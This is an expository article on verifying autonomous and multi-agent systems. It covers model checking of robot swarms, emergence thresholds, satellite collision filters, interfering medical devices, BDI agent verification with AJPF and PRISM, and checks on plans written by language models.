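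Faults can spread in a similar way. When a cloakroom robot stops because of a broken motor, its neighbours steer around it and may crowd a passage that was clear. Abeywickrama and colleagues therefore set limits for the damaged swarm as well as the healthy one. If half the robots lose half their wheels, for example, the number of robots standing still must rise by less than 10%.

### Agents that learned together

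When agents learn by trial and error, nobody writes down the rules that might conflict. The agents also train together, so each one's behaviour may depend on how the others happened to behave during training.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force study in which three simulated satellites learned to inspect another spacecraft by visiting 20 fixed points around it. When two points were less than 250 metres apart and the satellites' paths were likely to cross, a collision was effectively guaranteed. The satellites learned to avoid each other more easily when they travelled further between points, but this made their routes longer. Short trips were probably harder because the learned part of the system chose only the next destination, while a separate controller flew the satellite there, which left few choices that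 could prevent a collision.

In a follow-up study, *Exposure-Based Multi-Agent Inspection of a Tumbling Target Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aurand, Cutlip and colleagues (2023) trained several simulated satellites to inspect a tumbling target together. Each satellite broadcast its position and velocity but not which parts of the target it had photographed. The satellites still learned to divide the work, and together they inspected over 90% of the target. Learned cooperation can therefore be effective, but good coverage is not evidence that the satellites will stay apart.

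Designers can add a filter that corrects any command that would bring two satellites too close. Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, use one that limits the speed v at which two satellites approach each other:

v ≤ √(4a(d − 2r))

Here d is the distance between their centres, r is the safety radius of each satellite, and a is the maximum acceleration its thrusters can produce. A satellite that brakes alone needs a distance of v²/2a to stop the approach. The formula assumes that both brake, which reduces the distance to v²/4a.

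With the paper's thrust of 1 newton, mass of 12 kilograms and radius of 5 metres, two satellites 100 metres apart could approach each other at up to 5.5 metres per second. They have 90 metres to stop, which is exactly enough if both brake. If only one brakes, it needs 180 metres. TCAS had the same weakness because it also relied on someone else's response. In practice, a separate speed limit close to the target gives the satellites more margin. Dunlap and colleagues also assume that the filter has the position and velocity of every other satellite, but it might not if a radio link failed.

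### Several devices, one patient

Medical devices can interfere with each other without exchanging messages, because they act on the same body. Cardiologists documented this in patients who had a pacemaker and a separate implanted defibrillator. The pacemaker sends an electrical pulse when it detects no heartbeat. The defibrillator gives a shock when it detects ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping.

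During fibrillation, the heart's electrical signals can be too weak for a pacemaker to detect, so it starts pacing, as it should when a heart appears silent. A separate defibrillator may register the pacemaker's strong, regular pulses as a normal heartbeat and withhold the shock. Each device responds correctly to the signal it receives, but the patient may die. Doctors reduced the risk by testing the two devices together and choosing pacemaker leads that produce smaller signals. Manufacturers later built pacing into most defibrillators.

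Automatic drug pumps could create a similar hazard. Suppose one pump controls the depth of anaesthesia with a drug that also lowers blood pressure, and a second pump gives a drug that raises it. If the patient starts to bleed, the second pump compensates, so the pressure reading stays normal for longer and staff lose an early warning. Meanwhile, the first pump keeps giving a drug that the patient is less and less able to tolerate. Testing each pump alone would not reveal this problem. A proof about either pump would have to state what it assumes about other treatments.

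### Many failures from one cause

Many agents can fail at the same time without affecting one another. During the Vivid Sydney festival in May 2026, almost 90 drones from a display of about a thousand fell into Darling Harbour. Mejias and Roberts (2026) report in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that radio interference was blamed. If that is right, the drones failed together because they all depended on radio signals in the same place.

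If each drone had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the operators would expect to lose about one, and losing 90 would be practically impossible. So bad luck can't explain the losses, but the drones could have shared a cause or knocked each other down. To distinguish these, engineers can ask whether a drone flying alone in the same conditions would also have failed. If so, the remedy is a more robust radio link or a safe response to losing the link. If not, they have to change how the drones react to each other. Both causes can contribute to the same accident, for instance if interference pushes a few drones off course and they hit others.

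### Unpredictable, or only hard to compute?

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "emergent". Behaviour is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts and how they interact. It is weakly emergent if someone could deduce it from that knowledge, but only through a long calculation or a simulation. Engineers don't always make clear which they mean. Abeywickrama and colleagues, for example, describe behaviours that "could not be predicted from the robot controllers alone". The word "alone" leaves open whether someone who also knew the room, the starting positions and the random disturbances could predict them.

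The failures above are emergent in the weak sense. Daymude and colleagues derived the deadlock from the robots' rule, shape and starting positions, although earlier experiments had not revealed it. EUROCONTROL's experts predicted problems with the TCAS reversal logic before monitoring found them in service. People who defend strong emergence are usually thinking of consciousness, and few would call a traffic jam strongly emergent. If group behaviour were strongly emergent, a proof about a model of the agents could not establish what the group would do.

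Even when emergence is weak, state explosion can make it impractical to work out how the agents will behave. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe each cloakroom robot with six states, so fifty robots have about 8 × 10³⁸ joint states. Computer scientists have proved that no single algorithm can answer every question about how such groups behave when the number of agents has no limit.

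## Can a property be proved for a group of any size?

No algorithm can answer every question of this kind, but researchers have settled some of them for all group sizes at once by restricting what the agents can sense and how they affect each other.

### Modelling a group

A model of a group usually starts with a template for one agent. The template lists the agent's local states and the actions its rules allow in each one. A local state holds everything the agent can base a decision on, such as its position, its heading and whether it is searching for something. A separate component, the environment, represents whatever the agents share, such as a food store or a radio channel.

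In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) build a group of any size by making n copies of the template. A joint state combines the local state of each agent with a state of the environment. At each step, every agent takes an action its rules allow. Its next local state depends on its current one, its action, the actions of nearby agents and the environment. A model checker can then search the joint states of those n agents as it would search the states of one drone.

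### What agents know and what they can achieve

Designers may want to specify what each agent can work out from its own position, as well as what happens. Epistemic logic adds an operator, K, for this purpose. "Kᵢ p" means that agent i knows p. It holds if p is true in every reachable joint state in which agent i has the same local state as it has now. This kind of knowledge involves no awareness, only information that settles the matter. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the example of robots that gather food:

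always (searchingᵢ → Kᵢ eventually depositedᵢ)

In words, whenever robot i starts searching, it knows that it will eventually deposit food in the nest.

Other logics describe what a coalition of agents can bring about. "⟨⟨A⟩⟩ p" means that the agents in A have strategies that make p true whatever the other agents do. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, model five computer servers, an attacker, and two defenders with a shared budget. One of their formulas reads:

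⟨⟨defender 1, defender 2⟩⟩ eventually always ¬compromised

The property requires that the defenders can permanently clear the attacker from a server. Using their tool, ATL\*AS, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli found that the defenders needed a budget of 10 to 14 units, depending on how they responded to suspicious signs. The tool's logic assumes that every agent has complete information, which real defenders lack. If agents have partial information but perfect memory, no algorithm can decide all formulas in the logic. The researchers therefore approximated the defenders' ignorance by limiting which actions the defenders could take.

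An older model checker, MCMAS, can check formulas about knowledge and simpler coalition formulas, in which each coalition operator applies to a single temporal operator. Combinations such as "eventually always" need a more powerful tool. In a test with six processes competing for one resource, ATL\*AS took 21 seconds, and an extension of MCMAS took nearly 17 hours.

### Counting the states

Even a crude model of a robot leads to state explosion. Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, faces north, south, east or west, and has two modes of movement. It has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 local states, so r robots have up to 200ʳ joint states. On an 8 by 8 grid, each robot has 512 local states.

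| Robots | Joint states, 5 × 5 grid | Joint states, 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 8 million | 134 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 69 billion |
| 10 | about 10²³ | about 10²⁷ |

A program that examined a million joint states per second would take eight seconds to check every state for three robots on the smaller grid, and about three billion years for ten robots. Enlarging the grid also adds states, but adding robots adds many more.

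### The alpha algorithm

These numbers come from a study of the alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping a swarm together that Nembrini described in a 2005 doctoral thesis. Each robot drives forward and regularly broadcasts a message to count the others in radio range. If fewer than α reply, the robot turns round, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. Once enough robots reply again, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing into a tight cluster.

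Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked whether every robot is connected infinitely often:

always eventually connectedᵢ, for every robot i

This is a modest requirement. With α = 1, four robots that separated permanently into two pairs would satisfy it.

Dixon and colleagues had to simplify the continuous movement of real robots. Their robots move one square at a time on a grid that wraps round, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot detects others in the eight squares around it, and α is 1. A robot in "forward" mode carries on while it is connected. If it loses contact, it turns round and switches to "coherence" mode, in which it drives straight on until it regains contact. It then turns left or right and returns to forward mode. A robot moves aside if another robot blocks the next square.

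The model also has to specify when each robot moves, and Dixon and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. They checked two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, and three robots on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 grids.

| When the robots move | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| In any order, as long as none stops for ever | Fails | Fails |
| Once each per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Once each per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
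| All at the same time | Holds | Fails |

The first version lets one robot take hundreds of steps while another stands still, although Dixon and colleagues had expected it to be the most realistic because robots share no clock. In one counterexample, two robots lose contact and then travel for ever, one west and one south, without coming into range again. Taking turns causes a similar problem, because a robot that loses contact may have to wait before it can react.

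The researchers concluded that simultaneous movement was the best approximation. Real robots move at almost the same speed and check their connections several times per step, so two that lose contact turn back at almost the same time. This argument is sensible, but the researchers settled on it after seeing the counterexamples, and observations of real robots are needed to support it.

The failure with three robots is harder to dismiss. The counterexample uses a 5 × 5 grid, where robots 1 and 2 travel north in one column and robot 3 starts beside them, facing south.

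| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 0, north | Row 1, north | Row 0, south |
| 2 | Row 1, north | Row 2, north | Row 4, south (contact lost) |
| 3 | Row 2, north | Row 3, north | Row 0, north |
| 4 | Row 3, north | Row 4, north | Row 1, north |

Robot 3 turns round at once but stays two rows behind robot 1, just out of range, and all three move at the same speed. Robots 1 and 2 still detect each other, so neither turns back.

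Dixon and colleagues doubled the radio range and, separately, raised α to 2, but in both cases three robots could still lose contact permanently. They also proved that, when all robots move at the same time, a counterexample that would work on an endless grid can be extended to every larger wraparound grid, so they did not need to check larger grids for the same flaw. Similar runs appeared in their simulation, which did not confine the robots to a small grid. Nembrini's thesis had already identified the weakness, which is that the swarm may not react when a robot's only link to it breaks.

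### A different model gives different answers

In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) first made Dixon's model smaller. Shifting or turning all the robots together on a wraparound grid doesn't change their arrangement relative to one another, so the researchers described every position relative to one robot. The results stayed the same, but checking three robots on a 6 × 6 grid took seven minutes instead of almost ten hours. The researchers could now also check three robots on a 16 × 16 grid. Checking four robots on a 6 × 6 grid still exceeded their five-day limit, although they found a counterexample after restricting the starting positions.

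They then wrote a new model of the alpha algorithm, with a different rule for avoiding collisions and a memory of how many neighbours each robot last had. When two robots on a 5 × 5 grid moved in a fixed order, the requirement held, whereas it had failed in Dixon's model under the same conditions. It still failed for three robots on a 5 × 5 grid but held for three on smaller grids. But small grids are a weak test. On a 3 × 3 wraparound grid with a range of one square, every robot is always in range of every other, whatever the algorithm does.

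The two teams also disagreed about timing. Dixon and colleagues preferred to have the robots move simultaneously. Antuña and colleagues rejected this because it allows two neighbouring robots to swap squares by passing through each other. Antuña's team thought their new model was closer to how the alpha algorithm was meant to work, but left open whether either model contained a mistake.

Both teams ran exhaustive searches with the same model checker, NuSMV, and got different answers because their models differed. Engineers can test a counterexample in a simulator or on real robots, as Dixon and colleagues did in simulation. When a property holds in the model, they have no single run to test, and their confidence depends on how well the model matches the robots. The failure with three robots is the most credible result here because it appeared in both models, in simulation and in Nembrini's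 earlier work.

### From three robots to any number

A method that verifies a group of any size has to cover infinitely many models, one for each number of agents. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that this problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case.

If each agent in a row can store one symbol and exchange messages with the agents on either side, a row of n agents can imitate a computer with n cells of memory. The property "the program never finishes" holds for every n only if the program would run for ever on a computer with unlimited memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether this is true for every program, so no algorithm can decide for every system whether a property holds for groups of any size.

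Many swarms are much simpler than a row of memory cells. If the agents are identical, which agent is in which state often doesn't matter, so the model can record only how many agents are in each state. For three robots with 200 local states each, this reduces 8 million joint states to about 1.35 million. For ten, it reduces 10²³ to about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, which is still far too many to list.

The counts still grow with the group, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, discard the exact counts as well. Their model follows a few agents individually and, for the rest, records only which local states contain at least one agent. When an agent leaves a local state, the model allows both for others remaining there and for the state now being empty. A single finite model can therefore represent groups of every size.

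If the property holds in this model, it holds for every larger group. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model may include runs that no actual group could produce. Kouvaros and Lomuscio then look for a cutoff, a group size beyond which adding agents never changes whether the property holds. Once they find one, they check each group up to that size. Some systems have no cutoff, so the search may never end.

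For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the search found a cutoff of three robots in about nine minutes. Three robots failed the connection requirement, so every larger group in the model fails it too. In the counterexample, all three robots start on the same square. Two go east and stay together, while the third goes west, loses contact, then turns and follows them forever without catching up. With a hundred robots, 99 can go east and one west, with the same result. By contrast, when Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked larger groups directly, five robots took 197 seconds and seven exceeded the time limit.

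The proof covers any number of robots only because the model lets robots share a square, which real robots cannot do. The method cannot handle collision avoidance because it assumes a finite space.

### Emergence as a threshold

Some properties hold only in large groups. For example, three robots may be too few to surround an oil spill that thirty can surround. An attempt to prove such a property for every group size would fail because of the small groups, and it wouldn't tell the operator whether a large enough group can do the task.

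In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore call a property emergent if there is some threshold t such that every group of t or more agents satisfies it. This definition is precise enough for a computer to check, but unlike the ordinary meaning of emergence, it does not require the behaviour to be surprising or hard to predict. A property that holds for every group size also counts as emergent. A useful behaviour that appears with 20 robots but disappears with 200 because of crowding does not.

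Their procedure for finding the threshold is sound and also complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer. It avoids the general undecidability by imposing strict limits:

- All the agents are copies of one template with finitely many states, although the method can be extended to several templates.
- The agents move at the same time in a finite space.
- An agent reacts to which actions occur around it, but not to how many agents perform them.

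Suppose an extra agent starts in the same state as an existing one and copies everything it does. Because of the limit on counting, the other agents behave exactly as before. A larger group can therefore do everything a smaller one can, and perhaps more.

This growth in behaviour could in principle continue forever, because an endless run might use up a new agent each time it repeated a cycle. But beyond a certain number of repetitions, which depends on how deeply a formula's temporal operators are nested, further repetitions don't affect whether the formula is true. Kouvaros and Lomuscio cut each run short once it reaches that point. That leaves a finite number of runs, and they calculate how many agents are enough to produce all of them.

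The groups at or above a calculated threshold size either all satisfy the formula or all violate it. Checking one group of the threshold size therefore shows whether every larger group satisfies it. Engineers can check smaller groups individually, if they have enough time and memory. The calculated threshold may not be the smallest possible, so engineers may have to check a larger group than necessary.

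Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the procedure to a simplified version of the beta algorithm, which Nembrini designed to correct the weakness in alpha. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours can still detect the lost robot. If too few can, it turns back. Two robots that lost contact with a third would therefore turn back, even though they were still connected to each other. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked whether every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot, directly or through others.

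On a 5 × 5 grid with a range of one square, they calculated a threshold of 16. They report that the property is false for 16 robots, which makes it false for every larger group as well. The result is less damaging to the beta algorithm than it may appear. Permanent connection is a much stronger requirement than regaining contact infinitely often, and the authors set β, the number of neighbours that must still detect a lost robot, to zero. (They describe a robot as turning back if the number is less than β, which could never happen at zero, so their model presumably also turns it back when the number equals β.)

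### Groups that act at random

A single bad run violates these properties, however unlikely it is. Suppose each of a hundred robots picks one of four headings at random. The chance that 99 go east and one goes west is about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁹. A method that ignores probability cannot distinguish a failure this unlikely from a much more likely one.

In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) extend the threshold definition to properties such as "with probability at least 0.99, the robots visit every square within seven steps". In a large enough group, at least one robot will almost certainly choose each action that could occur at a given step. The method checks a model in which all these actions happen, then calculates how many robots are needed to make that assumption likely enough. It is sound and complete as long as the property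 has a time limit.

The example is a swarm that patrols a wraparound grid. Each square keeps a count of visits, and each robot moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest count, breaking ties at random. All the robots start in one corner. The table shows how many robots are enough to cover the whole grid with each probability, within seven steps on the 3 × 3 grid and 13 steps on the 5 × 5 grid. Each move takes three steps, so these limits leave just enough time to reach the farthest square.

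| Required probability | Robots, 3 × 3 grid | Robots, 5 × 5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 26 | 105 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 145 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 183 |

The number 51 is easy to reproduce. On the 3 × 3 grid, a robot has four choices for its first move and two for its second, which gives eight equally likely routes. The chance that none of 51 robots takes a particular route is (7/8)⁵¹, or about 0.0011. With eight routes, the chance that at least one goes unused is just under 1%. However, about 24 robots would be enough, because two routes lead to each of the farthest squares.

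On a 10 × 10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to establish that a threshold exists but ran out of time while calculating it. An operator would then know that some number of robots is enough, but not what that number is.

Without a time limit, the problem becomes undecidable again. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2022) presents a procedure that always stops but sometimes returns no answer. In one example, devices send messages over four radio channels while jammers try to block them. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one. For any number of transmitters and jammers, the probability of failing to deliver six messages in 45 rounds is at most 0.0026, and for 14 messages it is at most 0.51. Both bounds are the failure probabilities for a channel that is jammed in every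 round, so adding jammers cannot raise them.

In another of their examples, a larger group performs worse. Robots moving along a track have to stop in a target area, but some have no position sensor and stop when another robot signals. The sensors are inaccurate, and each additional robot with a sensor increases the chance that one of them signals too early. The method can only show that the chance of a robot without a sensor stopping in the wrong place is at most 1, so it gives no guarantee for groups of every size.

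### Proofs from each robot's surroundings

Another approach avoids joint states almost entirely. In *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm*, Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2018) consider identical robots that must arrange themselves in a pattern, such as a triangle, without communicating or knowing their absolute positions. Each robot detects only nearby robots. If it can detect a neighbour in any of eight surrounding positions, and always has at least one neighbour, it has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible local states, however large the swarm is.

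The designers list the local states that occur in the finished pattern. A robot in one of these states stays where it is, and a robot in any other state tries to move around its neighbours. The designers have to prove that the robots can all be in listed states only when they form the desired pattern, that some sequence of moves leads to that pattern from every permitted starting arrangement, and that no move causes a collision or splits the swarm.

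Analysing local states makes most of this work independent of the number of robots. But the proof assumes that the robots start as one connected group, share a common direction such as north, and can detect whether a neighbour is moving. A robot moves only while its neighbours are still. The proof also puts no limit on how long the robots take to form the pattern. A sequence of moves to the pattern always exists, but robots that choose their moves at random may take a long time to find it.

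### Comparing the model with real robots

In their cloakroom study, Abeywickrama and colleagues tested whether conclusions from a model hold for physical robots. They built a model that counts the robots in each state, using data from 1,000 runs of a simple simulator and ten runs of a more realistic one. They then ran five trials with real robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. Each run lasted 200 seconds.

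Model checking showed that robots could enter the forbidden area in front of the fire exit, and both simulators and the physical trials confirmed it. It also showed that the robots in the simpler simulator were more often avoiding obstacles than doing useful work, which could lead to livelock. The team plans to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour. However, the model was based on simulation runs, so even an exhaustive search of it would not reveal a dangerous behaviour that never occurred in those runs.

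The physical robots also broke the rules for longer than the simulation predicted.

| Average time per 200-second run | Realistic simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden area | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

Five trials are too few to measure these differences precisely, and the cameras tracking the robots recorded their positions only 79% to 90% of the time. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that accumulate during a simulation. They expect the differences to shrink with many more trials, but consider that many physical tests too expensive.

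## How can an agent's choices be verified?

Real robots rarely match a model exactly, as the cloakroom trials showed. Dennis and colleagues therefore limit their proofs to the program that makes the decisions, which they can describe exactly.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

The agent is a program written in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) style. A belief is a statement stored in the program's memory, such as "the site is clear". Unlike knowledge in epistemic logic, it may be false. A goal is a statement the program is meant to make true, and it becomes an intention once the program selects a plan for it. Each plan has a trigger, a list of actions, and a guard, which is a condition on the beliefs that must hold before the plan can start.

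In each cycle, the program reads new sensor information and messages, updates its beliefs, selects an intention and a plan whose guard holds, and carries out the next step. The sensing layer sends it only facts such as "site clear" or "thruster broken", not raw measurements, which limits the number of different inputs.

A model checker called AJPF can search an agent's possible choices exhaustively. It runs the agent's program itself, not a simplified description of it. Wherever new information could arrive, AJPF supplies one combination of beliefs, follows the consequences, then backtracks and tries the next. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of a robot with two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. The robot can believe there is an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so there are four combinations to check. If the programmer has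 given the path plan priority, the robot drives on when it detects both a path and an obstacle. Dennis says this kind of mistake, where several events coincide, is typical of those the method finds.

### A drone that lands only on a clear site

Suppose a delivery drone has two plans. If it believes the site is clear, it descends to five metres and then touches down. Otherwise it hovers and checks again. The requirement is:

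always (touches down → believes the site is clear)

Dennis and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time but actions do, so new readings arrive only when the agent acts. The checker therefore has to try both possible readings again after the descent.

| Reading before the descent | Reading at five metres | Original program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not clear | – | Hovers | Hovers |
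| Clear | Clear | Touches down | Touches down |
| Clear | Not clear | Touches down (violation) | Climbs and hovers |

The original program checks its guard only once, so it completes the landing even if someone walks onto the site during the descent. The repaired program makes touching down a separate plan with its own guard. There are then four possible situations, because the drone is either high or low and either believes the site is clear or doesn't. It lands in only one of them, and in that one it believes the site is clear. The requirement therefore holds on every run, however long.

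The checker cannot prove a different requirement, "The drone never lands on an occupied site". The model so far contains readings but no site. If an engineer adds a site that may be occupied whatever the camera reports, the checker finds a run in which the site is occupied, both readings are "clear", and the drone lands. The readings are the program's only information about the site, so rewriting the plans cannot prevent this unless the drone never lands at all.

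The proof needs an extra assumption:

always (believes the site is clear → the site is clear)

The drone touches down only if its agent believes the landing site is clear, and the proof assumes that this belief is correct. A single undetected person would make that assumption false. Even if it holds, it guarantees only that the site is clear when the final descent begins, and someone could still step under the drone in the last five metres.

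### Joining the proof to the rest of the system

Dennis and colleagues combine the two kinds of proof in a cruise-control program. Other researchers had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a car never hits the one in front if it obeys a rule about the gap between them. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second before it reacts and brakes at 5 m/s², it needs about 111 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², needs about 56 metres. The gap is safe if it exceeds about 55 metres.

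The decision-making program receives the belief "safe" when the gap is large enough, and does none of this arithmetic itself. Dennis and colleagues proved that it accelerates only when it has that belief. The collision proof also requires the rear car to brake promptly when the gap is too small. AJPF's specification language cannot express time limits. For a study of cars joining a convoy, Dennis describes using a second model checker, UPPAAL, to handle timing with simplified versions of the agents.

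Trying every combination of beliefs also takes a lot of computing time. The cruise control has four possible inputs: safe to accelerate, at the speed limit, driver braking and driver accelerating. That gives 16 combinations each time the car acts. Engineers can reduce the number by assuming that the driver never presses both pedals and accelerates only when it is safe. For one property, these assumptions cut the search from 4,906 states to 1,677, and the time from about 32 minutes to eight.

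Drivers do not always behave this way, so Dennis uses the same assumptions to generate a runtime monitor. In one test, the researchers removed the code that stopped a driver from accelerating dangerously. The altered program still passed the faster check, because that check assumed a careful driver. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected that the assumption had failed.

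### Searching for a survivor

The most complete small example in the paper by Dennis and colleagues is a robot searching a collapsed building, represented by a three-by-three grid. At most one person is trapped there, and the robot can sense a person only in its own square. A second robot lifts rubble. The table gives the results obtained on a laptop.

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the searcher believes it can leave, it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty | 52 | 31 s |
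| If the searcher never believes it has detected a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square | 13 | 14 s |
| If the searcher believes it has found the person, it eventually messages the lifter | 52 | 18 s |
| If the lifter receives the message, it eventually believes the person is free | 28 | 7 s |
| If all messages arrive and the searcher believes it has found the person, the lifter eventually believes the person is free | 254 | 78 s |
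| If the lifter believes a person is at some position, it eventually intends to free them or believes they are free | 41 | 23 s |

The fifth property follows from the third and fourth if messages always arrive. Checking those two separately took 80 states and 25 seconds in total, about a third of what the combined check needed.

Larger grids slow the checker sharply. Checking the first property on a six-by-six grid took 14 minutes, even though there were only 187 states. Dennis and colleagues blame the programming language, which is slow at working out which squares remain unchecked.

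None of these properties establishes that the robot finds anyone. The second concerns only where the robot believes it has been, and the program records each new position before the wheels turn, so a robot with jammed wheels would satisfy it without leaving its first square. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that building a real robot this way would be dangerous.

The proof that the robot finds the person relies on three added assumptions: the sensor is always right, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. If the robot never detected anyone, it would visit every square, including the person's, and the sensor would then detect them. So the robot must find the person eventually. The proof fails if the person can move, because they might always be in a different square from the robot.

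### Choices and outcomes

Dennis and colleagues argue that the crucial thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. They say that any attempt to prove what happens in the world depends on assumptions that may be hidden in a complicated model. Their method states these assumptions explicitly, so engineers can examine each one separately.

The exact wording of such a property matters. "The drone never lands on a site it believes is occupied" is weaker than "the drone never lands without believing the site is clear". If the camera fails and the program has no belief either way, only the stronger rule forbids a landing. *Practical Verification* contains a similar mismatch. Its general safety formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, but the English explanation requires only that the agent never believe something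 bad is happening.

The difference can matter in real designs. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a robot inspecting a nuclear waste store. One of its plans can start only if the program holds neither of two beliefs that signal radiation at the robot's location. If the radiation sensor failed silently, this condition would still be met, so another component has to detect the failure.

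One objection to verifying only an agent's choices is that accidents often result from false beliefs. A proof about the older TCAS software's choices, for example, could have succeeded even though the software was built on the false assumption that its own crew would comply. Similarly, a drone could hit people on the ground even if it had stored the word "clear".

Defenders of the method can reply that it helps engineers locate faults. If engineers have proved that the drone lands only when it believes the site is clear, and it lands on someone anyway, the fault must lie in the sensing, the landing itself or the proof's assumptions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* similarly distinguishes a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit from one that speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. The first car needs better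 information, while the second raises the question of whether the rules should allow that choice.

The method also resembles how people judge human operators. Safety analyses of crewed aircraft usually assume that a pilot with adequate information will try to keep the aircraft safe. With a BDI program, engineers can check whether the agent will do the same.

People expect a pilot to look carefully before landing, and would not excuse one who sincerely believed the runway was clear but hadn't checked. Verification can cover some of this care, for example by requiring two recent readings before a landing, but it cannot establish that the readings are correct. A proof covers the program's decisions, while the risk to people also depends on how often its beliefs are wrong.

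### Adding sensor errors and chance

*Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, links AJPF to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. AJPF explores the program as before but labels each branch with its probability, then exports the result for PRISM to check. The example is an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects a possible collision 90% of the time. AJPF alone proves that the aircraft takes evasive action whenever it believes a collision is coming. PRISM calculates that the aircraft takes evasive action with probability 0.9 when a collision is possible. This equals the radar's detection rate, so the result mainly confirms that the link between the tools works.

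The calculation becomes more informative when a program can repeat a decision. Suppose the delivery drone's camera reports an occupied site as clear one time in ten, independently each time, and someone has fallen asleep on the site. The drone lands on them only if it makes this mistake at both heights, which has a chance of 1 in 100. If the camera reports the site as occupied, however, the repaired program hovers or climbs and then tries again. After n attempts, the chance that it has landed on the sleeper is:

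1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that the camera misses the sleeper at least once reaches 50% after 69 attempts and approaches certainty if the drone keeps trying indefinitely. The program still satisfies its proved requirement in every run. Limiting the drone to three attempts reduces the chance to about 3%. But if the camera misses the sleeper because of a dark blanket, it may miss them every time, and the real risk is much higher.

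*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) analysed a whole mission in this way. A drone has 900 seconds to search an arena for three objects and carry each to a deposit site. It may drop an object, need to recharge or make an emergency landing. Small simulations supplied the time and battery charge used by actions such as approaching an object. The resulting model had about 116 million states.

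| Outcome | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mission completed | 0.679 | 0.761 |
| Arena searched but objects missed | 0.181 | 0.262 |
| Emergency landing | 0.055 | 0.063 |

The ranges come from rounding: PRISM needed whole numbers for the times, so the researchers let each one round up or down. Building the model took about eight minutes, and checking a property took between five and 14 minutes. Simulating 10,000 missions would have estimated the success rate to within about one percentage point, but it would have taken more than two weeks. Hoffmann and colleagues had not yet proved that their model matched the simulations behind it, so the probabilities describe the model and may not apply to a real drone.

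### When a language model writes the plan

Engineers have begun to use language models to turn plain-language instructions into plans for robots and drones. AJPF's method does not carry over to these models, partly because they have too many possible inputs to check. The delivery drone's program receives one of two readings, but an instruction of 20 word fragments, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. A language model also has no list of plans with guards and no store of beliefs that a checker can inspect. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) adds that nobody has a formal specification of the correct answer to a plain-language request, so it is unclear what a proof would have to establish.

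Researchers check each plan after the language model has written it. A plan is a finite list of actions, so checking one is much easier than checking every plan the model could write. *SLoSa* (2026) describes a verifier that first tests whether each action is possible after the previous one. The verifier tests the plan against the safety rules only if the whole plan can run. A planner could therefore have a low rate of recorded safety violations partly because many of its plans cannot run and are never tested against the rules.

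Some checkers also measure how well a plan satisfies a rule. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses signal temporal logic, which applies to quantities such as distance and time. If a robot must stay at least five metres from a wall, a path whose closest point is seven metres away passes with a margin of two, while a path that comes within four metres has a margin of minus one, and the planner has to produce a new one. The system checks the route first and then the timing, and repeats the process until both pass.

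A plan that was safe when the checker approved it may become unsafe before the robot carries it out. For example, someone may walk onto a drone's landing site while it descends. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a system called Safety Chip, which checks each action when the language model proposes it and removes those that would break a rule.

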